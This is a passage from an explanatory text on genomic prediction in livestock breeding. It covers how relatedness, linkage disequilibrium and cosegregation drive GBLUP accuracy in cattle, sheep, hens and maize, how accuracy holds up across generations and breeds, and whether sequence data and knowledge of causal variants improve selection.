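- **Relatedness only.** The causal variants were on different chromosomes from the markers, and the two sets of chromosomes had independent histories. Each test animal had seven half-siblings in the training set.
- **Relatedness and cosegregation.** Markers and variants shared chromosomes, but the researchers redrew the founders' variants at random, which removed the LD. Each test animal again had seven half-siblings.
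- **All three.** Markers and variants shared chromosomes and were in LD, and each test animal had seven half-siblings.

In the relatedness-only version, GBLUP's accuracy was 0.22, although every marker was on a chromosome that had no effect on the trait. The model's thousands of estimated marker effects all reflected family membership. With LD only, the accuracy was 0.47, and with all three kinds of information it was 0.56. Cosegregation added little because seven half-siblings are too few to show clearly which stretches of their father's chromosomes are favorable.

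These accuracies aren't additive, so relatedness has no single share of the 0.56. Relatedness alone gives 0.22, but relatedness and cosegregation together add only 0.09 to the accuracy from LD. Much of the information about a calf that comes from its half-siblings is also available from the rest of the breed.

Markers were a rather poor substitute for the pedigree in this role. A traditional index based on the records of the same seven half-siblings has an accuracy of about 0.35, and GBLUP did worse because its similarities are noisy. Two unrelated animals never have a similarity of exactly zero, so the records of hundreds of such animals get small weights when they should get none. The 47,831 markers also overlap heavily in what they measure, so they were equivalent to only about 2,000 independent ones for detecting relatives.

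Enlarging the training set brings in more unrelated animals, which made predictions worse when they relied only on relatedness. The information from LD increased at the same time. When the training set grew from 98 to 1,995 animals, the advantage of including half-siblings shrank from 0.21 to 0.05. This is encouraging for cattle breeders because it suggests that larger training sets shift the accuracy towards LD, its more durable source.

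Relatedness also affects which animals breeders choose. With 98 training animals, the predicted values of half-siblings had a correlation of 0.81, so a breeder who selected the top few would have drawn mostly from the same families and increased inbreeding. With 1,995 training animals, the correlation was 0.37. The correlation was nearly the same whether or not the simulation included LD and cosegregation.

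Cosegregation matters more in maize, where breeders test large families of full siblings. Habier and colleagues simulated 15 such families with 450 training plants, 30 of them close relatives of each test plant. Relatedness alone gave an accuracy of 0.56. Cosegregation raised it by 0.09, and LD added only a little more.

They then used the same training plants to predict the next generation, and measured accuracy within families, where relatedness plays no part. Accuracy did not change when LD was the only source of information. It fell by 0.17 when the model had to rely on cosegregation, and by 0.11 when it could use all the sources. They found this loss surprisingly large and suggested that the model had been relying on long stretches of chromosome, which break up quickly.

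### Bulls with and without close relatives

Researchers can choose which relatives of the test animals to keep in the training set, though they can't move the causal variants of real cattle to other chromosomes. In *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010) used 3,863 German Holstein bulls and 40,588 markers, and limited how closely any training bull could be related to any test bull. On the scale they used, father and son have a relationship of 0.5.

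With a ceiling of 0.6, the training set could include a test bull's father, full brothers and half-brothers. A ceiling of 0.49 excluded fathers and full brothers, and a ceiling of 0.249 excluded half-brothers too. The strictest ceiling, 0.1249, was just below the relationship between first cousins. The training set had about 2,096 bulls in every case, so fewer records couldn't explain a drop in accuracy.

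Excluding fathers and full brothers from the training set made almost no difference to the genomic predictions, perhaps because few test bulls had any there. As the ceiling on the relationship between training and test bulls dropped from 0.49 to 0.1249, accuracy fell for all four traits with both GBLUP and BayesB. The average relationship was practically the same under the three higher ceilings. The half-brothers, ten per test bull on average, accounted for the difference in accuracy.

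To estimate the accuracy that LD alone would give, the researchers compared the accuracy of genomic and pedigree predictions under each ceiling. They then extended the trend to the point where a pedigree would have no predictive value. The table shows these estimates next to the highest accuracy for each trait.

| Trait | Highest accuracy | LD alone, BayesB | LD alone, GBLUP | LD alone, BayesB, 1,048 training bulls | LD alone, GBLUP, 1,048 training bulls |
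|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Fat yield | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Protein yield | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Somatic cell score | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each LD figure is extrapolated from four points, one of which depends on only 176 test bulls, so small differences mean little. "LD" also has a looser meaning here than in the 2013 simulations, covering any association between positions among these bulls, including ones that arose recently within families.

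Even so, predictions with similar overall accuracy may not last equally well. In the table, overall accuracy was 0.60 for protein yield and 0.58 for somatic cell score, but GBLUP's accuracy from LD was 0.17 for protein and 0.29 for cell score. The prediction for cell score should therefore hold up better once the close relatives are gone.

The choice of method also seems to matter more here than in ordinary comparisons, where BayesB and GBLUP are usually almost equally accurate. For milk yield, BayesB got nearly twice as much accuracy from LD as GBLUP did. Habier and colleagues explain that a model that uses every marker is good at detecting relatives, while BayesB fitted only about 400 markers at a time and so relied more on those near causal variants.

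The faster breeding that makes GEBVs so valuable may also make them less accurate, because it can leave new calves without close relatives that have records. Suppose breeders choose a tested bull's sons by their DNA at 18 months and mate them at once. The next generation of sons is ready for selection two and a half years later, but it takes about four years to get records from a bull's daughters. The new calves' fathers and half-brothers therefore have no records yet. In 2010, Habier and colleagues expected accuracy for such calves to be no better than under the 0.249 ceiling. Farmers have since genotyped millions of cows, whose own milk records can fill part of the gap.

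### What is left without relatives

Some accuracy remains when an animal has no known relatives in the training set. Clark, Hickey and colleagues (2012), in *The importance of information on relatives*, simulated a population with 1,750 training animals and a trait with a heritability of 0.3. GBLUP's accuracy was 0.57 for animals with 20 half-siblings in the training set, 0.41 for those with nothing closer than cousins, and 0.34 when the training animals had lived nine generations earlier. For the same three groups, the accuracy of predictions from a ten-generation pedigree was 0.42, 0.21 and 0.03.

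Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in real Merino sheep for the depth of the eye muscle, a valuable cut of meat. The accuracy of GBLUP was 0.43 for closely related rams, 0.29 for distant relatives and 0.28 for rams with no pedigree link to the training flock. Pedigree prediction did slightly better than GBLUP for the close relatives, at 0.46, but had no accuracy for the unrelated rams. Each group had only about 50 or 60 rams, so these figures are rough. They call the accuracy that remains for unrelated animals the baseline accuracy.

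Daetwyler, Kemper and colleagues (2012) ran a test similar to the wrong-chromosome experiment, but on live animals. In *Components of the accuracy of genomic prediction in a multi-breed sheep population*, they predicted traits of Australian sheep using the markers on just one chromosome. In the best case, this gave 86% of the accuracy of using all 48,640 markers. One chromosome is enough to show which sheep belong to the same breed or family, but it is unlikely to contain all the causal variants. Daetwyler and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy came from population structure, meaning the division of the sheep into breeds, strains and families.

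As a check, they fitted principal components, which summarise that structure, alongside the markers. Accuracy within breeds fell as they included more components, then levelled off. They speculate that the remaining accuracy came from LD.

The 86% can't be assumed to hold for dairy cattle, because it is a maximum and comes from a mixed population in which the animals' breed and strain alone are informative. LD was the largest source of accuracy in the 2013 simulation of cattle from a single population. Both results are consistent with the same model, and a breeder would have to test which is closer for a particular herd and trait.

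### Choosing the test animals

Researchers usually test a predictor by cross-validation. They hide the records of some animals, predict them from the remaining animals, and repeat this until they have predicted every animal's records. If they pick the hidden animals at random, most will have siblings or cousins in the training set.

Luan, Woolliams and colleagues (2012), in *The importance of identity-by-state information for the accuracy of genomic selection*, held out random sixths of 1,086 Italian Brown Swiss bulls. They compared ordinary GBLUP with a version that counted DNA as shared only if they could trace it to a common ancestor in the known pedigree. For milk yield, the restricted version had a reliability of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for ordinary GBLUP, and a model that combined the two also reached 0.60. This suggests that old LD added little accuracy in this test, since the restricted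 version could not use it.

The restricted version reached a reliability of 0.55 with just one generation of pedigree, and going back more than three generations added almost nothing. The researchers infer that most of the information came from common ancestors fewer than four generations back.

This is consistent with the evidence that LD can be used to predict unrelated animals. When the training set includes close relatives, the model can predict with little reliance on LD, and a random split almost guarantees that the training set includes them. Luan and colleagues point out that their test measures prediction for bulls that could have been in the training set but happened not to be. Breeders instead want predictions for young bulls, whose genotypes differ systematically from those of the older bulls in the training set.

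In the German study, Habier and colleagues also argued that cross-validation that ignores family structure gives breeders too little information. That seems right for a breeding program that plans several generations ahead, but a random split is still a fair test for a farmer who will only score calves whose uncles and half-brothers have records. In a good test, the test animals are as closely related to the training animals as the animals scored in practice will be. Researchers who fit probes to language models similarly have to choose how much their test texts should resemble their training texts.

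Breeders can also estimate how accurate an individual animal's score is likely to be. In simulations by Clark and colleagues, the animal's average relationship to its ten closest relatives in the training set was the best guide to accuracy of the measures they tried, while its average relationship to the whole training set was a poor one. The bulls awaiting selection in Germany in 2010 were well placed in terms of close relatives, since 83% of those born in 2007 had a training bull at least as closely related as a half-brother.

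### What recombination does to a score

When an animal makes sperm or eggs, the two copies of each chromosome swap sections, a process called recombination. It separates markers from the variants they used to accompany. If it separates a given pair in a proportion r of sperm and eggs, the association between them after t generations is

association after t generations = original association × (1 − r)ᵗ

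A marker very close to a variant might have a recombination rate of r = 0.01, in which case 95% of the association remains after five generations. For a marker further along the chromosome with r = 0.2, only 33% remains.

LD lasts longer than cosegregation because founders' chromosomes have been through many generations of recombination, so the remaining associations are mostly between close neighbors, which rarely separate. A family that is one generation old has had hardly any recombination, so within it a marker can predict a distant variant. GBLUP cannot distinguish the two kinds of association and spreads the estimated effect over both near and distant markers.

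The three-marker example shows what happens to an individual score. The estimated effects were 1.2 for markers 1 and 2 and 0 for marker 3. Suppose that only marker 2 is causal, with an effect of 3, and that recombination produces a chromosome with the good letter at marker 1 and the bad letter at marker 2. A calf that inherits this chromosome from one parent and a chromosome with both good letters from the other has the code 1 at marker 1 and 0 at marker 2. A calf that inherits the recombined chromosome from both parents has the codes 1 and −1.

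| Calf's marker codes | Predicted value | True value if marker 2 is causal | True value if marker 1 is causal | Highest possible reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The last calf, like bull D, gets an average score although its true value is −3, the lowest in the example.

The last column comes from a general result that Stricker, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *On the inverse association between the number of QTL*, work out. They split a candidate's marker codes into two parts. One part is a weighted combination of the training animals' codes. The other has a similarity of zero to every training animal, and the training records contain no information about its effect on the trait. The quantity

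k² = (sum of squares of the predictable part) / (sum of squares of all the codes)

is the largest reliability that the prediction can reach, if marker effects are independent draws with equal variance, as GBLUP assumes.

In the example, every weighted combination of the training bulls' codes has equal values at markers 1 and 2. The codes (1, 0, 0) are the sum of a predictable part, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is such a combination, and a remainder, (0.5, −0.5, 0), which has zero similarity to both bulls. The sum of squares is 0.5 for the predictable part and 1 for the whole, so k² is 0.5. The codes (1, −1, 0) have no predictable part.

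Recording thousands more daughters of the same two bulls would make the estimate of the predictable part more precise, but it would not change k² or the unpredictable part. The breeder needs records on animals in which the two markers have already separated.

### Five generations of hens

Poultry breeders can watch this process in a few years because hens reproduce quickly. In *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (2011), Wolc, Arango and colleagues followed a commercial line of brown-egg layers, using 23,356 markers and 16 traits, including egg weight, shell color and the number of eggs laid. They fitted their models on early generations, then used them to make predictions for later ones without adding any new records.

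A pedigree relationship halves with each generation, so the accuracy of a pedigree prediction should fall to about 71% (the square root of one half) of its previous value each time. The hens' pedigree predictions declined at about that rate, and for some traits they were practically useless after more than three generations.

The genomic predictions lasted longer, but their accuracy fell fastest at first. A model trained on generation 0 had an accuracy of 0.43 in generation 1 and 0.33 in generation 2. If the accuracy had come entirely from relatedness, it would have fallen to about 0.30 in generation 2, so the early loss was nearly as steep as for pedigree predictions. The decline then slowed, presumably because most of the accuracy that came from relatedness was already gone.

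When the researchers added the records from generation 1 and refitted the model, accuracy in generation 2 rose to 0.49. Some of that improvement came from roughly doubling the number of genotyped birds. Still, Wolc and colleagues recommend retraining every generation. They say it is unrealistic to hope, as people did early on, that breeders could train a model once and then stop recording traits that are costly to measure.

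After five generations, traits with few causal variants, such as egg weight and body weight, kept about twice as much accuracy as the most polygenic ones. Wolc and colleagues ranked the traits by the share of markers to which BayesCπ gave no effect, a rough sign of how few causal variants a trait has. The remaining accuracy was 0.52 with BayesCπ and 0.43 with GBLUP for the four traits with the highest share, and 0.23 and 0.24 for the four with the lowest.

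Stricker and colleagues offer one reason for such a difference. If only a few hundred markers matter for a trait and there are more training animals than that, the training animals can cover every combination a new animal might have at those markers. They can't do this for a trait that depends on thousands of positions.

Across all 16 traits, BayesCπ and BayesA maintained their accuracy no better than GBLUP. This supports BayesB-like methods less strongly than the German milk results did, but with about 300 test birds per generation, the test could have detected only a large difference.

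Other populations have lost accuracy at very different speeds. According to *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, Hollifield and colleagues followed commercial pigs for nine generations and found that accuracy fell by 19% for growth traits and 41% for fitness traits. Those declines are measured from the first generation after training, so they exclude any earlier loss. In the simulated breeding schemes of *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, accuracy without updates was mostly down to about 0.2 by the second generation and close to zero by the fourth. Updating the model in the second generation brought accuracy back to about 0.75.

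Selection itself is one likely reason that accuracy falls quickly. When breeders choose parents by their scores, the variants that the markers track best become common first, and eventually every animal has them. The remaining differences among the animals are then disproportionately ones the model never captured. Wolc and colleagues cite simulations by Muir in which accuracy fell much faster under selection on GEBVs than under random mating.

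The usual explanations for the decline in accuracy are weaker relationships and fading linkage disequilibrium (LD). *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* reports a slower decline in simulations where the model handled known causal variants separately and those variants explained 80% of the genetic variance.

### Other breeds and other ancestries

Two breeds may have been separate for hundreds of generations, so predicting one from the other is much harder than predicting grandchildren. *Genomic prediction and genome-wide association study for dagginess*, a study by New Zealand researchers, tested this in sheep. Dagginess is the amount of dung stuck in a sheep's wool. At three months of age, prediction accuracy was 0.34 in Romneys and 0.56 in Coopworths, which were both in the training set, and −0.07 in Texels, which were not. Accuracy was 0.35 and 0.39 in two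 crossbred groups that were also missing from the training set but had more than 30% of their ancestry from breeds in it. Shared ancestry evidently mattered more than whether the breed itself was in the training set.

Haque, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with a far larger training set. In *Genomic breeding value prediction and accuracy assessment for carcass traits*, they trained GBLUP on 18,625 steers of the common Hanwoo breed to make predictions for Jeju Black cattle, a rare Korean breed. The accuracy for eye muscle area was 0.22, compared with 0.65 when they trained on only 1,264 Jeju Black cattle. For carcass weight, the accuracy was 0.23 with Hanwoo training and 0.46 with Jeju Black training. For marbling, the fat within the meat, the two were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.55.

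The comparison somewhat favors the Jeju training set, because those animals are closely related and the researchers split them at random. Part of the 0.65 therefore comes from family information that a stricter split would remove. But even without the comparison, the Hanwoo figure for eye muscle area is low for the number of steers used.

GBLUP also produces a theoretical accuracy for each animal, which Haque and colleagues calculated alongside the measured accuracy. For eye muscle area, the theoretical accuracy was 0.47 with Hanwoo training and 0.46 with Jeju training. These figures would have given a breeder no reason to prefer either training set, even though the measured accuracies differed by a factor of three. The formula uses relationships and variances, and assumes that a marker has the same effect in both breeds. Only a comparison with real Jeju carcasses could show that this assumption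 was wrong.

LD is similarly strong in both breeds at short distances. Markers 10,000 DNA letters apart had an average squared correlation of 0.39 in Hanwoo and 0.37 in Jeju Black cattle. But because a squared correlation has no sign, LD would look equally strong in both breeds even if a marker's G went with the version of a variant that increases weight in one breed and the version that decreases it in the other. Haque and colleagues suggest that such reversals, and differences in how common each letter is, made the Hanwoo effects unsuitable for Jeju cattle. *Leveraging Fst and Genetic Distance to Optimize Reference Sets* gives much the same reasons why prediction across breeds is generally inaccurate, and adds that a variant's own effect can differ between breeds.

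Combining several breeds in one training set can help when a breed has few records. In *Evaluation of Multi‐Breed Genomic Prediction Models for Carcass and Reproductive Traits*, Bermann, Baldi and colleagues found that this improved predictions in zebu cattle for several combinations of breed and trait with few records, but generally helped the Nellore populations less. They recommend it as a supplement to collecting more records on the breed itself.

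Polygenic scores, which add up marker effects to predict a person's height or disease risk, have the same problem. Their training sets consist mostly of people with European ancestry, and the scores tend to be less accurate for everyone else, especially people with African ancestry. LD extends over shorter distances in humans than in livestock, and over shorter distances still in African populations, so a marker that tracks a causal variant well in Europeans may track it poorly elsewhere. Environments and the frequencies of causal variants also differ between populations. For these reasons, a difference between two populations' average scores is not good evidence of a genetic difference in the trait.

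## Does a breeder need to know the causes?

If a prediction fails in another breed because its markers no longer track the causal variants, an obvious remedy is to put the causal variants into the model, since recombination can't separate a variant from its own effect. Breeders can now attempt this because sequencing reads almost all of the 2.8 billion letters in a cow's DNA, and molecular biologists can identify many of the stretches that are active in a given tissue. The gains have been modest so far. Johnsson (2023), in *The big challenge for livestock genomics is to make sequence data pay*, discusses why sequence data rarely improves predictions consistently.

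### Functional markers against ordinary ones

Alemu, Lopdell and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of genomic prediction accuracies in dairy cattle lactation traits*, gave a prediction model for New Zealand dairy cows one of two kinds of marker. One kind had some evidence of a biological function. The other was an equal number of markers picked at random from a standard chip, whose designers had deliberately avoided functional variants. The functional markers came from five sources:

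- **Association with milk traits.** A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests positions one at a time for a statistical link with a trait. This one used 38,085 cows.
- **Gene activity.** The researchers measured RNA in udder samples and looked for variants linked to how much RNA a gene produces or how cells cut and join it.
- **Histone marks.** DNA winds around proteins called histones, and chemical marks on them show which stretches are active.
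- **Open chromatin.** Cells keep some DNA loosely packed so that proteins can reach it.
- **Coding variants.** These probably change a protein.

The cows that supplied this evidence were not among the 91,214 used to test the predictions. The researchers used BayesCπ with cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the test cows at a time. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the predictions and the cows' own corrected records. The table shows the percentage difference in accuracy compared with using the same number of random chip markers.

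| Functional markers | Number | Fat content | Protein content | Milk volume | Fat yield | Protein yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAS | 1,124 | +57.8 | +48.3 | +15.4 | +13.8 | +3.2 |
| Coding variants | 1,389 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +1.3 | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Histone marks | 4,496 | +9.7 | +6.4 | +2.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Open chromatin | 9,068 | +2.4 | +3.1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Gene activity, all types | 10,576 | +2.2 | +4.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
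| All functional markers | 32,595 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

The GWAS markers did by far the best, although the researchers chose them for their association with milk traits and not for any known function. Coding variants have the most obvious biological role, but they were barely better than random markers for three traits and worse for the other two. Milk records from the same population evidently helped more than evidence about what a variant does. However, some smaller groups of gene-activity markers did well. A set of 608 variants linked to RNA splicing raised accuracy for protein content by 18.5%.

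Another reason the percentages at the top of the table are large is that the 1,124 random markers used for comparison leave wide gaps in the genome and so predict poorly. For milk volume, 6,416 markers from the GWAS and gene-activity sets reached a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the same number of random markers and 0.496 for the full chip. With all 32,595 functional markers, the largest gain over the chip was 3%.

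A panel of 15,932 functional markers performed about as well as a chip with twice as many markers. The correlations for fat content were 0.760 with the panel and 0.756 with the chip, and those for protein yield were 0.436 and 0.447. Alemu and colleagues warn that such a panel might work poorly for other breeds and for traits such as health, and that a custom chip could cost more than it saves. They also split the cows at random, which favors ordinary markers, so functional markers might have a larger advantage among distant relatives.

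Yuan, Gillon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of genomic selection models using whole genome sequence data*, split their animals by age instead. They trained the models on 13,461 Belgian Blue cows and predicted the muscling of 3,047 younger ones. The breed's official method, GBLUP with an ordinary chip, had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.79. Using 11.3 million variants from across the genome raised reliability by an average of 1.6 percentage points with GBLUP and 1.8 with BayesR.

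They then added labels that showed which variants were coding, which affected gene activity and so on. A version of GBLUP with a separate relationship matrix for each class of variant gained another 1.2 points, but the corresponding version of BayesR lost 0.6 to 0.8 points.

Their best strategy raised reliability by 4.2 points over the official method. It combined about 1.7 million variants, most of them chosen for their likely function, with a model that gives every variant a small effect and a few variants an additional, larger one. But the same model did almost as well with a panel the researchers had chosen by removing near-duplicates, without regard to function, so little of the 4.2-point gain can be credited to biological knowledge.

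The models also gave inconsistent estimates of how much each type of variant contributes. One model attributed 15% of the genetic variance to variants that affect gene activity, while another attributed 4%. Two runs of a single model gave different estimates for coding variants but predicted equally well. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the accuracy came from capturing the many small effects and the few large ones, often through nearby non-causal markers.

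Belgian Blues also show that a known cause can be useless for ranking. Their extreme muscling is associated with an 11-letter deletion in the myostatin gene. Selection has fixed this deletion in the breed, so it can't explain why one Belgian Blue is more muscular than another.

The results for Australian Angus cattle were weaker still. Kamprasert, Aliloo and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of using preselected markers from imputed whole-genome sequence for genomic prediction*, compared a standard chip with seven other marker sets for four traits. Adding markers from a GWAS of separate Angus animals raised GBLUP's accuracy by 0.010 to 0.022. They also used Gene Ontology, a public catalog of gene functions, to find genes involved in processes such as muscle development, and added about 84,000 markers from those genes. Accuracy for fat within muscle fell from 0.578 to 0.549.

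None of the marker sets differed significantly from the chip. Kamprasert and colleagues suggest that the public databases helped little because they draw on other populations, while the GWAS used the target population.

### Why the chip already does most of the work

Ben Zaabza, Ferdosi and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and computational challenges in large-scale whole-genome sequencing data analysis*, give a formula for how much of the genetic variance a set of markers can capture:

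share captured = m / (m + Mₑ)

Here m is the number of markers and Mₑ is the number of independent chromosome segments, roughly the number of separate pieces in which the population inherits its DNA. With 50,000 markers and 3,000 segments, the share is 94%, which leaves only 6% for sequencing to add. One estimate for Holsteins is about 15,000 segments, which would lower the share to 77%. In a population with 300,000 segments, the same chip would capture only 14%. The formula assumes that causal variants resemble chip markers, so it overestimates the share when causal variants are rarer than the markers.

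Cattle breeds have few segments because they have few ancestors. Artificial insemination lets one bull father a great many calves, and the Holstein breed has an effective population size of about 100, meaning it loses genetic variety about as fast as an idealized population of 100 animals. Animals in such populations share blocks of DNA 1 to 5 million letters long. A chip with 50,000 markers has one about every 56,000 letters, so each block contains 18 to 90 markers, which is plenty to show which version of the block a calf inherited.

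Another reason GBLUP gains little from sequence data is that it uses markers only to calculate how similar the animals are. Ben Zaabza and colleagues compared similarities calculated from sequence data with similarities from chips of different sizes. The two were slightly closer with 50,000 markers than with 10,000, and adding more made no difference. If the similarities stay the same, so do the scores, even when every causal variant is in the data. If the calculation used 11 million markers, a thousand causal variants would make up less than 0.01% of them.

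Methods such as BayesB and BayesR can give the causal variants more weight, but they must first identify them. Within a block, a causal variant may have thousands of nearby variants that are nearly always inherited with it, so the records can hardly distinguish their effects. Animals in a small population share long blocks, which make prediction easier but causal variants harder to identify. Ben Zaabza and colleagues describe simulations with 2,000 causal variants. With an effective population size of 200, the researchers found many of the variants once each animal had extensive records on its offspring. With a size of 20, they found very few, even with near-perfect information on every animal.

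The sequence data are also less informative than they look. Researchers rarely sequence the animals they want to predict. Yuan and colleagues had full sequences for 230 bulls and used them to impute the cows' DNA, inferring the letters a chip doesn't read from those it does. Much of the data they added for each cow therefore followed from her chip genotype. Imputation works worst for rare variants, and they dropped those with a frequency below 1%.

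Better use of existing records can raise accuracy as much as better markers. In pigs, replacing 40,000 chip markers with 40,000 selected sequence variants raised the accuracy of BayesR from 0.55 to 0.59. Single-step GBLUP, which also uses the records of animals without genotypes, had an accuracy of 0.59 with the chip markers and 0.60 with the sequence variants.

### Where knowing the variants should help more

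Ben Zaabza and colleagues describe a simulation based on a real Belgian Blue pedigree in which the benefit of sequence data depended on how common the causal variants were. Sequence data improved accuracy over a chip by up to 30% when the variants had frequencies below 1%, but by less than 2% when they were as common as other variants. Chip designers choose markers that vary in many animals, and a common marker can't closely track a rare variant. The advantage of sequence data may matter most for disease and fertility, because selection tends to keep harmful variants rare.

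The benefit also depends on the number of causal variants and on whether the method can identify them. In an early simulation of sequence data for a single chromosome, BayesB had an accuracy of 0.97 with three causal variants and 0.83 with thirty, while GBLUP had an accuracy of about 0.5 in both cases. Some predictions remained almost perfect ten generations after training, as expected when a model has found the causal variants. Real traits probably have far more causal variants, which is one reason such results have not carried over to real herds.

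In another simulation, where a large population had shrunk to a small one, sequence data improved accuracy by 22% over a chip with about 600,000 markers. Researchers usually find a much smaller gain in real cattle, so either the simulation overstated the gain or the real data and methods still fail to capture some of it. Poor imputation of rare variants could explain part of the difference.

The clearest case for causal variants is prediction across breeds. In *Exploring the genetic architecture and improving genomic prediction accuracy*, Fang, Sahana and colleagues (2017) injected a bacterial toxin into the udders of healthy Holstein cows and sampled their livers before and after. The liver takes part in immunity and metabolism, so they expected genes that responded to the toxin to affect udder infections and milk. They grouped these genes into 145 overlapping sets and, for each set, fitted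 a GBLUP model with a separate relationship matrix for the variants in those genes.

Within a breed, the best set for each trait improved accuracy by an average of 3.2% in Holsteins and 3.9% in Jerseys. When the researchers trained on Holsteins and predicted Jerseys, the average improvement was 164%. That percentage is so large because ordinary GBLUP's accuracy averaged only 0.07 across the four traits. The average rose to 0.18.

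For protein yield, a set of 34 genes containing less than 0.01% of the variants raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.30. Fang and colleagues found the best sets by trying all 145 on the Jerseys they were predicting, so some of this improvement is probably luck. But the same 34 genes also improved predictions of protein yield within Holsteins, so luck is less likely to explain all of it. However, ordinary GBLUP trained on 975 Jerseys had an accuracy of 0.53 for this trait, so a breeder with that many Jersey records would gain little from the Holstein biology.

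### A model that predicts better and selects worse

All these studies judge models by how well they predict animals outside the training set. Valente, Morota and colleagues questioned this standard in a 2014 conference talk, *Causal Meaning of Genomic Predictors*, and *The Causal Meaning of Genomic Predictors* (2015) develops the argument. Breeders use a causal term, "additive genetic effects", but estimate these effects as if the task were only to predict. Selection depends on the causal meaning, because a breeder who changes which animals become parents expects the next generation to give more milk as a result. A model that picks up associations that don't reflect genetic effects can predict records well and still lead the breeder to choose the wrong parents.

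The 2015 paper demonstrates this with simulations about the choice of covariates, which are measurements that enter the model alongside the markers. A small example of this kind, with invented numbers, shows how a covariate can mislead. Suppose a breeder wants more milk and also has records of how severe each cow's udder infections were. The causes are:

- genotype → milk
- genotype → infection → milk
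- dirty bedding and bad luck → infection → milk

Each unit of infection reduces a cow's milk yield by 1,000 kg. Bull E's genes add 300 kg directly but raise infection by 0.4 units, so his breeding value is 300 − 400 = −100 kg. Bull F's genes add only 100 kg directly but lower infection by 0.2 units, so his breeding value is 100 + 200 = 300 kg.

A model with infection as a covariate compares cows that were equally infected. Its genetic scores therefore contain only the direct effects, 300 kg for E and 100 kg for F, and the breeder chooses E. But E's daughters also inherit the tendency to infection. On average, they will give 200 kg less than F's daughters would have, because each daughter receives half of her father's breeding value.

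This model would nevertheless win in cross-validation. Suppose the direct genetic effects have a standard deviation of 200 kg, the genetic part of infection 0.3 units, the environmental part 0.6 units, and all other influences on milk 250 kg. If these vary independently and both models estimate their effects perfectly, the correlations are:

| Correlation | Without infection in the model | With infection in the model |
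|---|---|---|
| Predicted and recorded milk | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Genetic score and breeding value for milk | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The second model predicts milk so well because it uses data on how infected each cow was, and most infection in this example comes from bedding and luck. Testing the genetic score alone would not expose the problem, because its correlation with milk records corrected for infection is 0.62, which still looks better than 0.49.

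Leaving out a covariate can be just as harmful. Suppose farmers who feed their cows well also prefer semen from bull G. His daughters then give more milk partly because of their feed, and a model that omits the farm will overestimate his breeding value. The model would still predict well on a random test split, because the test cows include other daughters of G on the same farms. Breeders avoid this error by correcting milk records for the herd.

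The breeder should include the farm in the model and leave out infection, because the farm influences both the choice of bull and the milk, while infection is one of the ways genes affect milk. Cross-validation scores can't show which of the two to include. To decide, the breeder needs to know how farms and cows work, but not what any gene does.

Covariates of this kind are common in evaluations. Kamprasert and colleagues included carcass weight in their model for fat within the muscle, so their scores describe an animal's genetic merit for fat at a given carcass weight. A beef breeder may well want that, but a model without carcass weight would estimate something else, and comparing the two models' accuracy wouldn't show which one the breeder should use.

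### A causal total without causal parts

A user of GBLUP could accept all this and still see no need to find causal variants. The breeder wants to know how the calves would differ if she bred from one bull instead of another. That is a causal question, but choosing a bull changes thousands of variants at once, so she needs the causal effect of his genes as a whole and not of each marker. In the three-marker example, bull C had a good score and a good true value whichever of the two markers was causal.

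The 2015 paper's argument concerns the effect of the genotype as a whole, so it is compatible with this reply. Gianola, who sees little mechanistic value in these models, was also listed as a speaker for the 2014 talk. A person can hold both views without contradiction.

The simulation with markers on the wrong chromosomes supports the reply. None of the marker effects was causal, but the scores had some accuracy because some families had better genes. If those families had instead lived on better farms, the marker effects could have looked the same. Whether the total is causal depends on where the association comes from, and a breeder can't determine that from the marker effects.

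The reply is weaker when the breeder has to choose among a bull's sons. A bull passes on only one of his two copies of each chromosome, apart from the sections they swap. Suppose his two copies of chromosome 1 differ in value by 600 kg and his two copies of chromosome 20 don't differ at all. A model could wrongly estimate a difference of 300 kg for each chromosome and still have the right total for the bull. If one son inherits the better copy of chromosome 1 and the copy of chromosome 20 with the lower estimate, and his brother inherits the other copy of each, the model would rank them equally, although their true values differ by 600 kg.

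The breeder therefore needs to know the total causal effect of each stretch of DNA that parents pass on intact. These stretches are still millions of letters long, so she doesn't need to know which letter in them matters. Recombination shortens them in every generation, which gives her another reason to keep retraining the model.

Inheritance also provides good evidence about the effects of these stretches. A calf receives one of its father's two copies of a chromosome stretch at random, much as patients in a medical trial are assigned a drug at random. If the daughters who received one copy give more milk than their half-sisters who received the other, farmers' preferences among bulls can't explain the difference. Something on that stretch of DNA must be responsible, provided that farmers don't treat the two groups differently for some other reason. Breeders can therefore learn that a stretch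 affects milk yield without finding the causal variant.

### Milk fat and the DGAT1 gene

For some tasks, the breeder does need to know the causal variant. Take milk fat, where geneticists know one of the main causes. The gene DGAT1, on chromosome 14, codes for an enzyme that completes the assembly of fat molecules. A variant called K232A replaces the amino acid lysine with alanine in this enzyme. Cows with the lysine version give richer milk, but less of it.

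This knowledge adds little to a ranking of cows by fat content. Ben Zaabza and colleagues note that GBLUP predicts fat content reasonably well even though a gene with such a large effect violates its assumptions. In New Zealand, the standard chip's correlation for fat content was 0.756, almost the same as that of the best small panel of functional markers. The chip has so many markers that some are close enough to DGAT1 to stand in for it. When GWAS markers were compared with random markers, 1,124 of each, the GWAS markers predicted fat content much better. This may be partly because none of the random markers was close enough to DGAT1 to stand in for it.

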